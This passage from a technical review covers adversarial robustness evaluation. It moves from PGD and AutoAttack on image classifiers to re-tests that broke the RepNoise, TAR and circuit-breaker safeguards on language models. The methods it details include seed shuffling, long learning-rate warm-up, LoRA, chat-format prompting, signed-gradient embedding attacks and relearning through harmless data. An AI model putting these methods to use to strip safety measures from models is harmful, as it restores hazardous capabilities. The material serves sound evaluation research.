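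A bumpy loss surface doesn't prove masking, however. The model trained with adversarial logit pairing alone has a peak right at the original picture, and it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the model is really robust or its loss surface is too distorted for the attack to succeed even with 10,000 restarts. Avoiding exact gradients didn't help the attacker much. The attack of Uesato and colleagues, which only estimates gradients, left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy from a single start, which makes it stronger than default PGD but much weaker than tuned PGD.

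The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern at a lower level. Here ε was 16, twice the usual value.

| Training method | 10 steps of 2, 1 start | 400 steps of 4, 1 start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Full adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

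Logit squeezing scores 11 points higher than full adversarial training under the default attack but 5 points lower under the strongest attack. Adversarial training also loses more than half of its accuracy in the second column, because 10 steps of size 2 are too few against any of these models at this ε. Once each run is long enough, the two methods differ in how much restarts affect them. The other 99 starts lower adversarial training's accuracy by 0.9 points but remove about three quarters of logit squeezing's remaining accuracy. The plots are consistent with this. The squeezed model has several peaks around some pictures, while the surface of the paired model looks suitable for gradient attacks.

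### AutoAttack and automatic step sizes

Mosbach and colleagues advised evaluators to search a grid of step sizes and step counts and then add many restarts. This works, but it takes a lot of computing and relies on the people who built a defence to search hard for its failures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even papers trying to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini, Athalye and colleagues could end up with poor tests. They set out to build a test that needs no tuning.

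Its core is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD for which the user chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies these large early steps. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two situations:

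- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then

At the first checkpoint, for example, the step size falls from 2ε to ε if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, the run resumes from the best image found so far. The early steps therefore explore the whole allowed range, and the later ones refine the best candidate. Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps, a longer run also spends more steps exploring.

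Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 of the classifiers. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was small, with accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. For most of these classifiers, a sensible fixed step size would have been nearly as good, and Auto-PGD's automatic step-size rule mainly removes the need to find it.

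Changing the loss made a bigger difference. PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the minus-log-probability from the MNIST example. With z for the logits and p for the probabilities computed from them, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is very confident in the correct class y, then p_y is almost 1 and every other p is almost 0, so every term in the formula is almost 0. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction whatever its step size. A defender can cause this without making the model any more robust. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first. Its probability is about 98%, and the gradient is usable. If the defender multiplies all logits by 100, the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the other probabilities round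 to zero in the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss rises as r approaches the correct class's logit. Multiplying all logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss in the example stays at −0.5. Across the 43 classifiers, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 48.5% with this loss and 54.0% with cross-entropy. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, slightly below the clean accuracy of 81.3%. A targeted version of Auto-PGD with the new loss left 41.2%.

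AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one start
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture
- FAB, also with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within ε
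- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries

Here, an attack aimed at one target class still succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. Using nine target classes has much the same effect as restarting the attack, since each target sends the search in a different direction. On one classifier, accuracy fell to 35.9% with nine targets, compared with 48.4% with five random restarts and no target.

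Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers published at leading conferences. Of the 49 classifiers without a random component, 48 scored below their published figures, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used a PGD attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and it is a good sign for AutoAttack that it nearly matched this much heavier search. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave results below the published figures.

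A lower score does not always mean a broken defence. Three of the CIFAR-10 results show the difference between the two, and why AutoAttack needs several attacks. One is for the pre-trained classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other two come from 2020 papers by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

| | Hendrycks | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy under attack | 57.4% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
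| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 57.2% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 54.9% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 55.3% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 62.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 54.9% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

The Hendrycks classifier's defence held. The four attacks give similar results against it, and the published figure was about 2.5 points too high. Against each of the other two classifiers, one attack fails almost completely while another succeeds on most images, so an evaluator who ran only the failing attack would have reported robust accuracy of 89.5% or 79.3%.

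Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings can be too weak, as on the Xiao classifier, where a later run of Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become the usual attack for testing robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls it a standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. It is also the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, and the newest competing models dated from 2024. An undefended model scored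 0.0%. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported in 2017.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, stronger attacks seem unlikely to lower these figures much further. On the companion leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top model's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of more unusual defences, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

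Standard attack settings help only if evaluators keep to them. To save compute, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the steps from 100 to 40, drops the FAB attack and tests a quarter of the images. The paper argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that more steps change little for robust ones. This is plausible for models with a smooth loss surface, but it was untrue of logit squeezing, and evaluators don't know in advance which kind of model they are testing. Comparisons within the paper remain fair if all its models are about equally easy to attack. Its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because a shorter attack can only make a model look more robust.

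Short default attacks still produce misleading results like those of 2018. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined image classifiers that attach a small simulated quantum circuit to an ordinary network. Under the default attacks of common software libraries, these hybrids beat a matched ordinary network in 94 of 96 comparisons. Those attacks took 10 steps, which on MNIST covered only part of the allowed range. One hybrid scored 25.3% under 10-step Auto-PGD, against 11.8% for the ordinary network. Under a full set of attacks, including 100-step runs, the scores were 4.3% and 3.0%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, but this evidently doesn't make up for taking too few steps.

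A small advantage survived the stronger attacks across all the hybrids. Azimi and colleagues traced it to random noise that the hybrids add to their input, since an ordinary network trained with the same noise did equally well. They also found that the DLR loss was much weaker than cross-entropy against their hybrids, while Croce and Hein saw the reverse on most models. Evaluators are therefore better off running both losses than choosing one.

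Two tests that use the same attack with the same number of steps can still give different results. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of queries to the model. They limited queries instead of steps because a step of one attack can use several times as many queries as a step of another. Only a few attacks did consistently well, and versions of the same attack from different software libraries gave significantly different results. They also found five programming errors, and noted that many implementations return the last picture tried even if an earlier one was better. An attack configuration should therefore name the library and its version along with the step size.

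Adaptive attacks still need someone to read the defence's code and write a new attack, but AI agents have begun to do this work. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 51 implementations of published image defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. The final version that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported 30% for a single newer model, Claude Opus 4, and 37% for several agents combined. On simplified versions written as teaching exercises, the combined agents reached 87%. Even these figures, now well over a year old, make it hard to justify testing a new defence only with default PGD. An agent's failure was weak evidence of robustness at that time, because the same agents also failed on most of the other published defences.

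## Learning rate, optimiser and random seed in attacks on safeguarded language models

Defences for language models soon went through the same cycle as defences for image classifiers. In 2024, researchers published RepNoise and TAR, which were meant to survive fine-tuning, and circuit breakers, which were meant to stop harmful answers whatever the prompt contains. All three did well in their developers' tests, but before the end of the year other researchers had broken them with the same types of attack, after changing settings such as the order of the training data, the warm-up and the optimiser.

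### How the defences work and what their developers claimed

Because a little fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusal training, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information behind harmful answers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} - \beta\,L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

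The first term keeps the model's predictions accurate on harmless text. The second has a minus sign, so minimising the total makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The third measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, layer by layer, and training shrinks that distance. Without the third term, the weights changed mostly in the last layers, and the stronger fine-tuning attacks undid the defence.

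The RepNoise defence was tested by fine-tuning the defended model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers to test questions on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Learning rate | Undefended, 1,000 examples | RepNoise, 1,000 examples | Undefended, 10,000 examples | RepNoise, 10,000 examples |
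|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Rosati and colleagues concluded that RepNoise was the only defence they tried that gave significant resistance to every attack. They say they chose the three rates arbitrarily from a usable range: lower rates did not make the model harmful, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ often left it unable to write fluently. They also warn in a footnote that a thorough search of the attack's settings can still defeat RepNoise, and they list larger attack datasets and harmful questions from a different dataset among the limitations. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that other defences trained into models before release may have similar limits against adaptive attacks.

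TAR (tampering attack resistance) trains a model against simulated attackers. Its developers started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first applied an unlearning step called Random Mapping, which assigns a random vector to each token and trains the model's activations on forget-set text to point along those vectors. Random Mapping alone lowered the model's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average.

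The second stage uses meta-learning, which is training that takes into account how the model will respond to further training. Researchers normally use it to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR's developers looked for starting weights from which an attacker makes no progress:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

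Here a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the set of weights after that attack, and the two λs set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping general ability. The developers repeated these steps 750 times:

- fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would
- at points along that run, measure how uncertain the attacked model is about held-out forget-set text
- compute the gradient that would make it more uncertain, and apply that gradient to the weights from before the attack
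- at the same time, apply a second gradient that preserves performance on the retain set

Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack. The developers avoided this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, a(θ) = θ + δ, which let them use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the original ones.

Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the model gives all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The developers had also tried raising the attacker's loss directly, but the model learned to make the loss explode only in the first few steps of an attack, and it stayed low at later steps.

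*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that a model defended with its method, TAR, had a biosecurity score of 28.1% before tampering and 35.2% on average after it, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Models defended with four other unlearning methods scored between 61% and 66% after tampering. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

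The number of attacks behind TAR's average depends on the version of the paper. Qi and colleagues quote an earlier version, which counted 28 adversaries and claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. The later version lists 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, all of 500 steps. Many of these attacks are similar; 20 of the 26 for biosecurity fine-tune on the same forget set with different settings. None uses a learning rate above 4 × 10⁻⁵, which was also the highest rate in the simulated attacks, and none warms up for more than 30 steps.

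Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer instead of the prompt. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that jailbreaks come in endless varieties, but that the internal states behind a harmful answer do not depend on which jailbreak produced it. They therefore trained small LoRA matrices to change those states:

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

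The first term applies to harmful text, where h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the new model. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training turns the new activations away from the old ones. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps the activations where they were. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on a single GPU. When the resulting model starts a harmful answer, it tends to drift into a refusal or nonsense.

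Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two models, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. On average, compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some attacks needed access to the model's internals, but none used fine-tuning, and the researchers make no claim about it.

### Running the same attack with shuffled data

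The order of the examples affects a fine-tuning run because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. RepNoise's evaluation code presented the examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same score.

In a re-test first published in December 2024, Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with the released model, code, data and settings. They reproduced the published scores without shuffling the data. They then shuffled the data and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new results, but at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model.

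Repeating the attack costs very little. Qi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, this would take under four minutes and cost about 20 cents, so five runs would cost about a dollar. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defence as one that forces the attacker to train for longer than their budget allows. Even five runs can miss a weakness. If one data order in five defeats the safeguard, a single run misses it 80% of the time and five runs miss it 33% of the time.

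For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks, again with five seeds each. They later added a fourth of the developers' attacks and two new ones. All six ran for 1,000 steps with AdamW and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The undefended model scores about 71% on the same biosecurity questions.

| Training data | Batch size | Schedule | Weights trained | Reported by TAR's developers | Found in the re-test |
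|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget set | 32 | constant | all | near chance | best run above 60% |
| forget set | 64 | constant | all | about 45% | best run above 60% |
| forget set | 64 | 30 steps of warm-up, then constant | all | near chance | best run above 60% |
| forget set | 64 | constant | LoRA | safeguard largely broken | same |
| forget set | 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then cosine decay | all | not tested | consistently recovers most of the score |
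| retain set | 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then cosine decay | all | not tested | recovers most of the score |

TAR's developers had meant to shuffle the data, but a software library overrode the seeds they set. The later version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that, as a result, the test attacks used only data orders that the defence had already trained against in simulated attacks. After correcting this, the developers saw the same variation at 1,000 steps. In five runs with different seeds, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps and then varied from run to run.

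The later version uses three seeds for each attack and claims resistance to hundreds of steps, a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. Such resistance is still weak security, because going from 500 to 1,000 steps costs the attacker about another dollar at the assumed price.

### The training code and LoRA

Two programs can run an attack with the same listed settings and still produce different results. Qi and colleagues replaced the TAR and RepNoise developers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks became more stable and generally more successful against TAR, and against RepNoise they made the model as harmful as the undefended one.

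An error in RepNoise's original attack code probably explains part of the difference. Examples in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The original code computed the loss on the question, the answer and the padding, whereas the replacement computed it only on the answer. Each update in the original code therefore partly trained the model to predict padding. The trainer was not the only difference, since the new tests also sampled the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token. The batch size is also uncertain, because Rosati and colleagues give it as 8, while Qi and colleagues list 4 as the setting in the released code.

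Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, although Rosati and colleagues describe the test questions as unseen. The overlap could have biased the scores in either direction, because both the defender and the attacker had trained on them. To remove the overlap, Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a separate test set of 699 questions. In this test, the RepNoise model did not differ significantly from the undefended model after both were attacked.

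Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA was enough to break the TAR safeguard. TAR's developers had already reported this, but only two of their attacks used LoRA, so the result had little effect on the average. LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model on limited hardware, so a threat model that includes fine-tuning should include it.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* states that TAR shows "varying robustness" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, and to some learning rates not used in its training. The paper takes this as a sign that TAR is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks. The biosecurity version was trained against six such attacks, all of which updated every weight, without warm-up, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵.

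TAR's developers expect that future work could fix these weaknesses easily, and they have some evidence. An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined training on the retain and forget sets, which raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the developers added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulated attacks, the score after the 500-step test attacks fell to 29.7%. So TAR can learn to resist an attack that its developers know about, even one several times longer than the simulated version, but this helps less with attacks that appear after release.

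### Warm-up and the large first gradients in TAR

Qi and colleagues also investigated why some of the original attacks on TAR tended to fail. They recorded the loss and the size of the gradient during two of these attacks, one with a constant learning rate and one with 30 steps of warm-up. In both, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights that ruin the model's performance.

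AdamW makes the explanation slightly more complicated. Because it rescales each update, the first one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. But a large gradient also means that the loss is changing steeply, so even a move of normal size can do a lot of damage. In either case, warm-up limits the damage. A linear warm-up over W steps sets the rate at step t to

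$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{W}, \qquad t \le W$$

With a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the schedules differ a lot in the first ten steps. The last column shows the sum of the ten learning rates, a rough measure of how far AdamW can move a weight in those steps.

| Schedule | Learning rate at step 1 | Sum over the first 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 steps of warm-up | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
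| 100 steps of warm-up | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The new attack used 100 steps of warm-up and then cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate to half its maximum at step 550 and to about zero at step 1,000. With this schedule, the early jump in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero. The attack consistently recovered most of the biosecurity score, whereas the earlier version, with 30 steps of warm-up and a constant rate, varied widely between seeds and sometimes failed.

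Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed overall. But the decay only starts after step 100, so it can't have removed a jump in the first few steps. Both versions took the same amount of computation, about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is roughly half the earlier estimate for a run of this kind, which assumed 512 tokens per example.

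TAR's developers interpreted the high loss differently. In their own 1,000-step attack, the loss never fell below 7, and the model's entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps. They took this as a sign that the training was working as intended. Both accounts can be true. TAR may well have produced the plateau its developers wanted, but an attacker can avoid it by starting slowly.

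TAR's effect resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, because the safeguard makes the attacker's optimisation unstable but leaves the knowledge in the model. But the attack on TAR needed smaller steps at the start, whereas Mosbach and colleagues broke logit squeezing with larger ones. An evaluator who tests a safeguard only by raising the learning rate could therefore miss the attack that works. LoRA may succeed against TAR for a related reason, though this conjecture would need its own test. One of LoRA's two added matrices normally starts at zero, so their product changes the model very little in the first steps.

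Qi and colleagues ran the new schedule for 1,000 steps, so it does not directly refute the later claim about 500 steps. But the developers' 500-step attacks used at most 30 warm-up steps, and therefore do not show that the claim holds against an attack with a long warm-up.

### Recovering knowledge without the removed data

The attacks described so far trained the model on the kind of text that its developers had tried to make it forget, so they could have succeeded by teaching the knowledge again even if it had been removed. Two other experiments in the re-test make this explanation less likely, since one involved no fine-tuning and the other used data without the removed content.

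In the test without fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues changed only how they asked the questions. The standard WMDP test presents a bare multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The first released version of TAR for biosecurity scored 24.0% on this test. When the researchers put each question into the chat format that Llama-3 normally receives, the score rose above 45%. The model replied in free text in this format, so human readers or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out its answers. Adding only the marker that normally opens a text, without the chat format, raised the score to 39.8%.

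TAR's developers traced the problem to many biology texts wrongly included in their retain set. They removed these texts and released a second version, which stayed between 24% and 28% with or without the chat format and the opening marker. The seed and warm-up results above come from this version.

The second version, though, had become worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and the model often answered with strings of unrelated words. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. A low WMDP score from such a model is weak evidence of selective forgetting, because the model may be failing at biology in general. The second version also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds than before, 32.2% compared with 22.2% on one benchmark.

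The other test used fine-tuning data without the removed content. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two such sets. One trained the model to act as an obedient assistant and begin its replies by agreeing. The other contained ordinary instructions and answers, chosen by comparing the model's internal representations of them rather than at random. Each attack trained on its 100 examples 25 times, or about 50 steps at a batch size of 64.

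Rosati and colleagues had also tried attacks with harmless examples and with the obedient role, and reported that RepNoise could withstand them. They had other evidence that the information was gone. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations was worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones after RepNoise, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not improve it. But the recovery from 100 harmless examples suggests that this classifier, which can only detect information arranged in a simple way, missed information that the model could still use.

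For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second version on the biology retain set, using the long warm-up and cosine decay, and recovered most of the biosecurity score. The developers' own tests had included retain-set attacks, but without warm-up. However, some of the retain set could have helped with the test questions, because the developers selected texts for relevance to biology, then put cellular biology in the forget set and the rest in the retain set.

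With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on the biology data also restored the model's scores on chemical security and cybersecurity. This result is harder to explain in the same way. Biology texts can hardly have taught the model cybersecurity in 1,000 steps, so at least the cybersecurity knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### Optimiser and starting point in attacks on circuit breakers

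The re-test of circuit breakers modified an attack that changes the model's input and leaves its weights fixed, as attacks on image classifiers do. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding attack adds embeddings to the prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. These embeddings don't have to match real words, and the attack sets no limit ε on how far they can move. The attacker needs the weights to compute the gradients and must be able to feed embeddings directly into the model, which someone who can only send text cannot do.

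This attack was one of nine in the original tests, and it succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests against the defended Mistral model and 9.6% against the defended Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low, because in other fields an attack with no limit on its changes should succeed every time. They modified the attack in three ways, without tuning any of them.

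The first change was to the optimiser. The original attack used plain gradient descent, which Schwinn and Geisler found very sensitive to the learning rate. They switched to signed gradient descent, which ignores the gradient's size, as PGD does. They kept the learning rate the same, but the steps could still change size. If the gradient for some number is 0.01, a signed step is 100 times as large as a plain one at the same rate. Readers therefore learn little from a learning rate unless the report also names the optimiser.

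Second, Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's starting point from a row of identical letters to a meaningful instruction. With the identical letters, the attacked models tended to agree to the request and then keep repeating the letter. Third, they collected a reply after every five steps of the attack, 20 for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

| Model and attack | Mistral | Llama-3 |
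|---|---|---|
| Undefended, original attack | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Circuit breakers, original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers, new optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Circuit breakers, with 20 replies judged as well | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes added no computation. The third also changes what counts as a success, since the attacker gets 20 chances instead of one. That is realistic for someone running a downloaded model, who can read all the replies and keep the best. Errors by the automatic judge are unlikely to explain the 100% success rate. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and found one mistake, but other replies to the same request were harmful. In a sample of 20 marked as harmless, they found three that were harmful.

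The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has ordinary refusal training. The 100% success rate therefore can't show whether circuit breakers are easier or harder to break than other safeguards. It refutes the claim that they are highly robust to embedding attacks, but leaves open how well they resist attacks made of ordinary text. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were finding hand-written jailbreaks that worked, but give no success rates.

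Zou and colleagues had called the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model for language models. That is true of a model behind a company's interface, but Schwinn and Geisler point out that the attack is relevant to open-weight models. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, and circuit breakers gave no protection against that in tests by TAR's developers. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on average 84.8% of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% against the same model with only its ordinary refusal training.

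## Training data and learning rate in attacks that relearn forgotten knowledge

Fine-tuning on harmless data restored knowledge in models treated with RepNoise and TAR, which suggests that both methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Researchers have also tested whether ordinary unlearning methods, which developers also use for personal data and copyrighted text, remove knowledge or only hide it. The answer often depends on the attacker's training data and learning rate.

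### How the main unlearning methods work

The simplest method is gradient ascent (GA). Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to a text, and GA lowers it for the texts in the forget set by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here D_f is the forget set and π_θ(x) is the probability of text x under the weights θ. The logarithm can fall without limit, so GA has no natural stopping point, and a long run wrecks the model.

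Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only rejected ones, namely the forget-set texts:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

For each text, the gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by 2σ(β log(π_θ/π_ref)). Here π_θ and π_ref are the text's probabilities under the current and original models, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.24 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 20, and about 0.01 after a fall of 50.

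Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, much like the Random Mapping step in TAR:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big]$$

In this formula, h(t) is the activation at token t in a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. After training, forget-set text produces much the same meaningless activation regardless of its content, so the later layers receive little useful information.

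Developers usually add a second loss term to preserve the model's performance on the retain set. With GA and NPO, this term is often the ordinary training loss on retain texts, while RMU's term penalises changes to the model's activations on those texts.

### What each choice of data can show

As with TAR, recovering knowledge is evidence that it was hidden rather than removed only if the attack data could not have taught it again. The choice of data therefore affects both how likely an attack is to succeed and what its success means.

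*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu et al., 2025) trained unlearned models on public material only loosely related to the forget set. Medical articles brought back harmful knowledge about bioweapons, and general wiki text about the Harry Potter books brought back passages the model had memorised word for word. The Harry Potter result is better evidence that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, because a general description of the books doesn't contain the passages, whereas a medical article might supply part of an answer about bioweapons. Both results matter for security, since anyone can download such data.

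A common version of this attack trains on the retain set. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran it on Zephyr-7B. Unlearning with RMU had lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, and one pass over the retain set raised it to 42.4%. The same training lowered the original model's score slightly, to 43.0%, so the retain texts probably didn't teach the answers.

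In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether training a model on some unlearned facts also recovers others. They divided the facts into two sets, T and V, so that knowing T helps as little as possible in guessing V. Dates of twentieth-century events suit this well because the year of one event reveals little about the year of another. The developer unlearns both sets, the attacker trains on T, and the evaluator measures accuracy on V. The attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

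This design makes reteaching unlikely but still gives the attacker data close to the target, so a failed attack is more informative than one that uses unrelated text. This depends on how the data is split, because questions about one virus may share background facts. Deeb and Roger therefore removed duplicates and skill-based questions from WMDP before using it.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this protocol with 80% of the facts in T. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.7%, and training on T raised accuracy on V to 54.6%. V has only about 41 of the 203 questions, so small differences between methods on this test mean little.

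Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the training data least related to the forget set. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, they fine-tuned RMU-treated models on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of their hazardous capabilities. The knowledge must have survived unlearning, because ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology.

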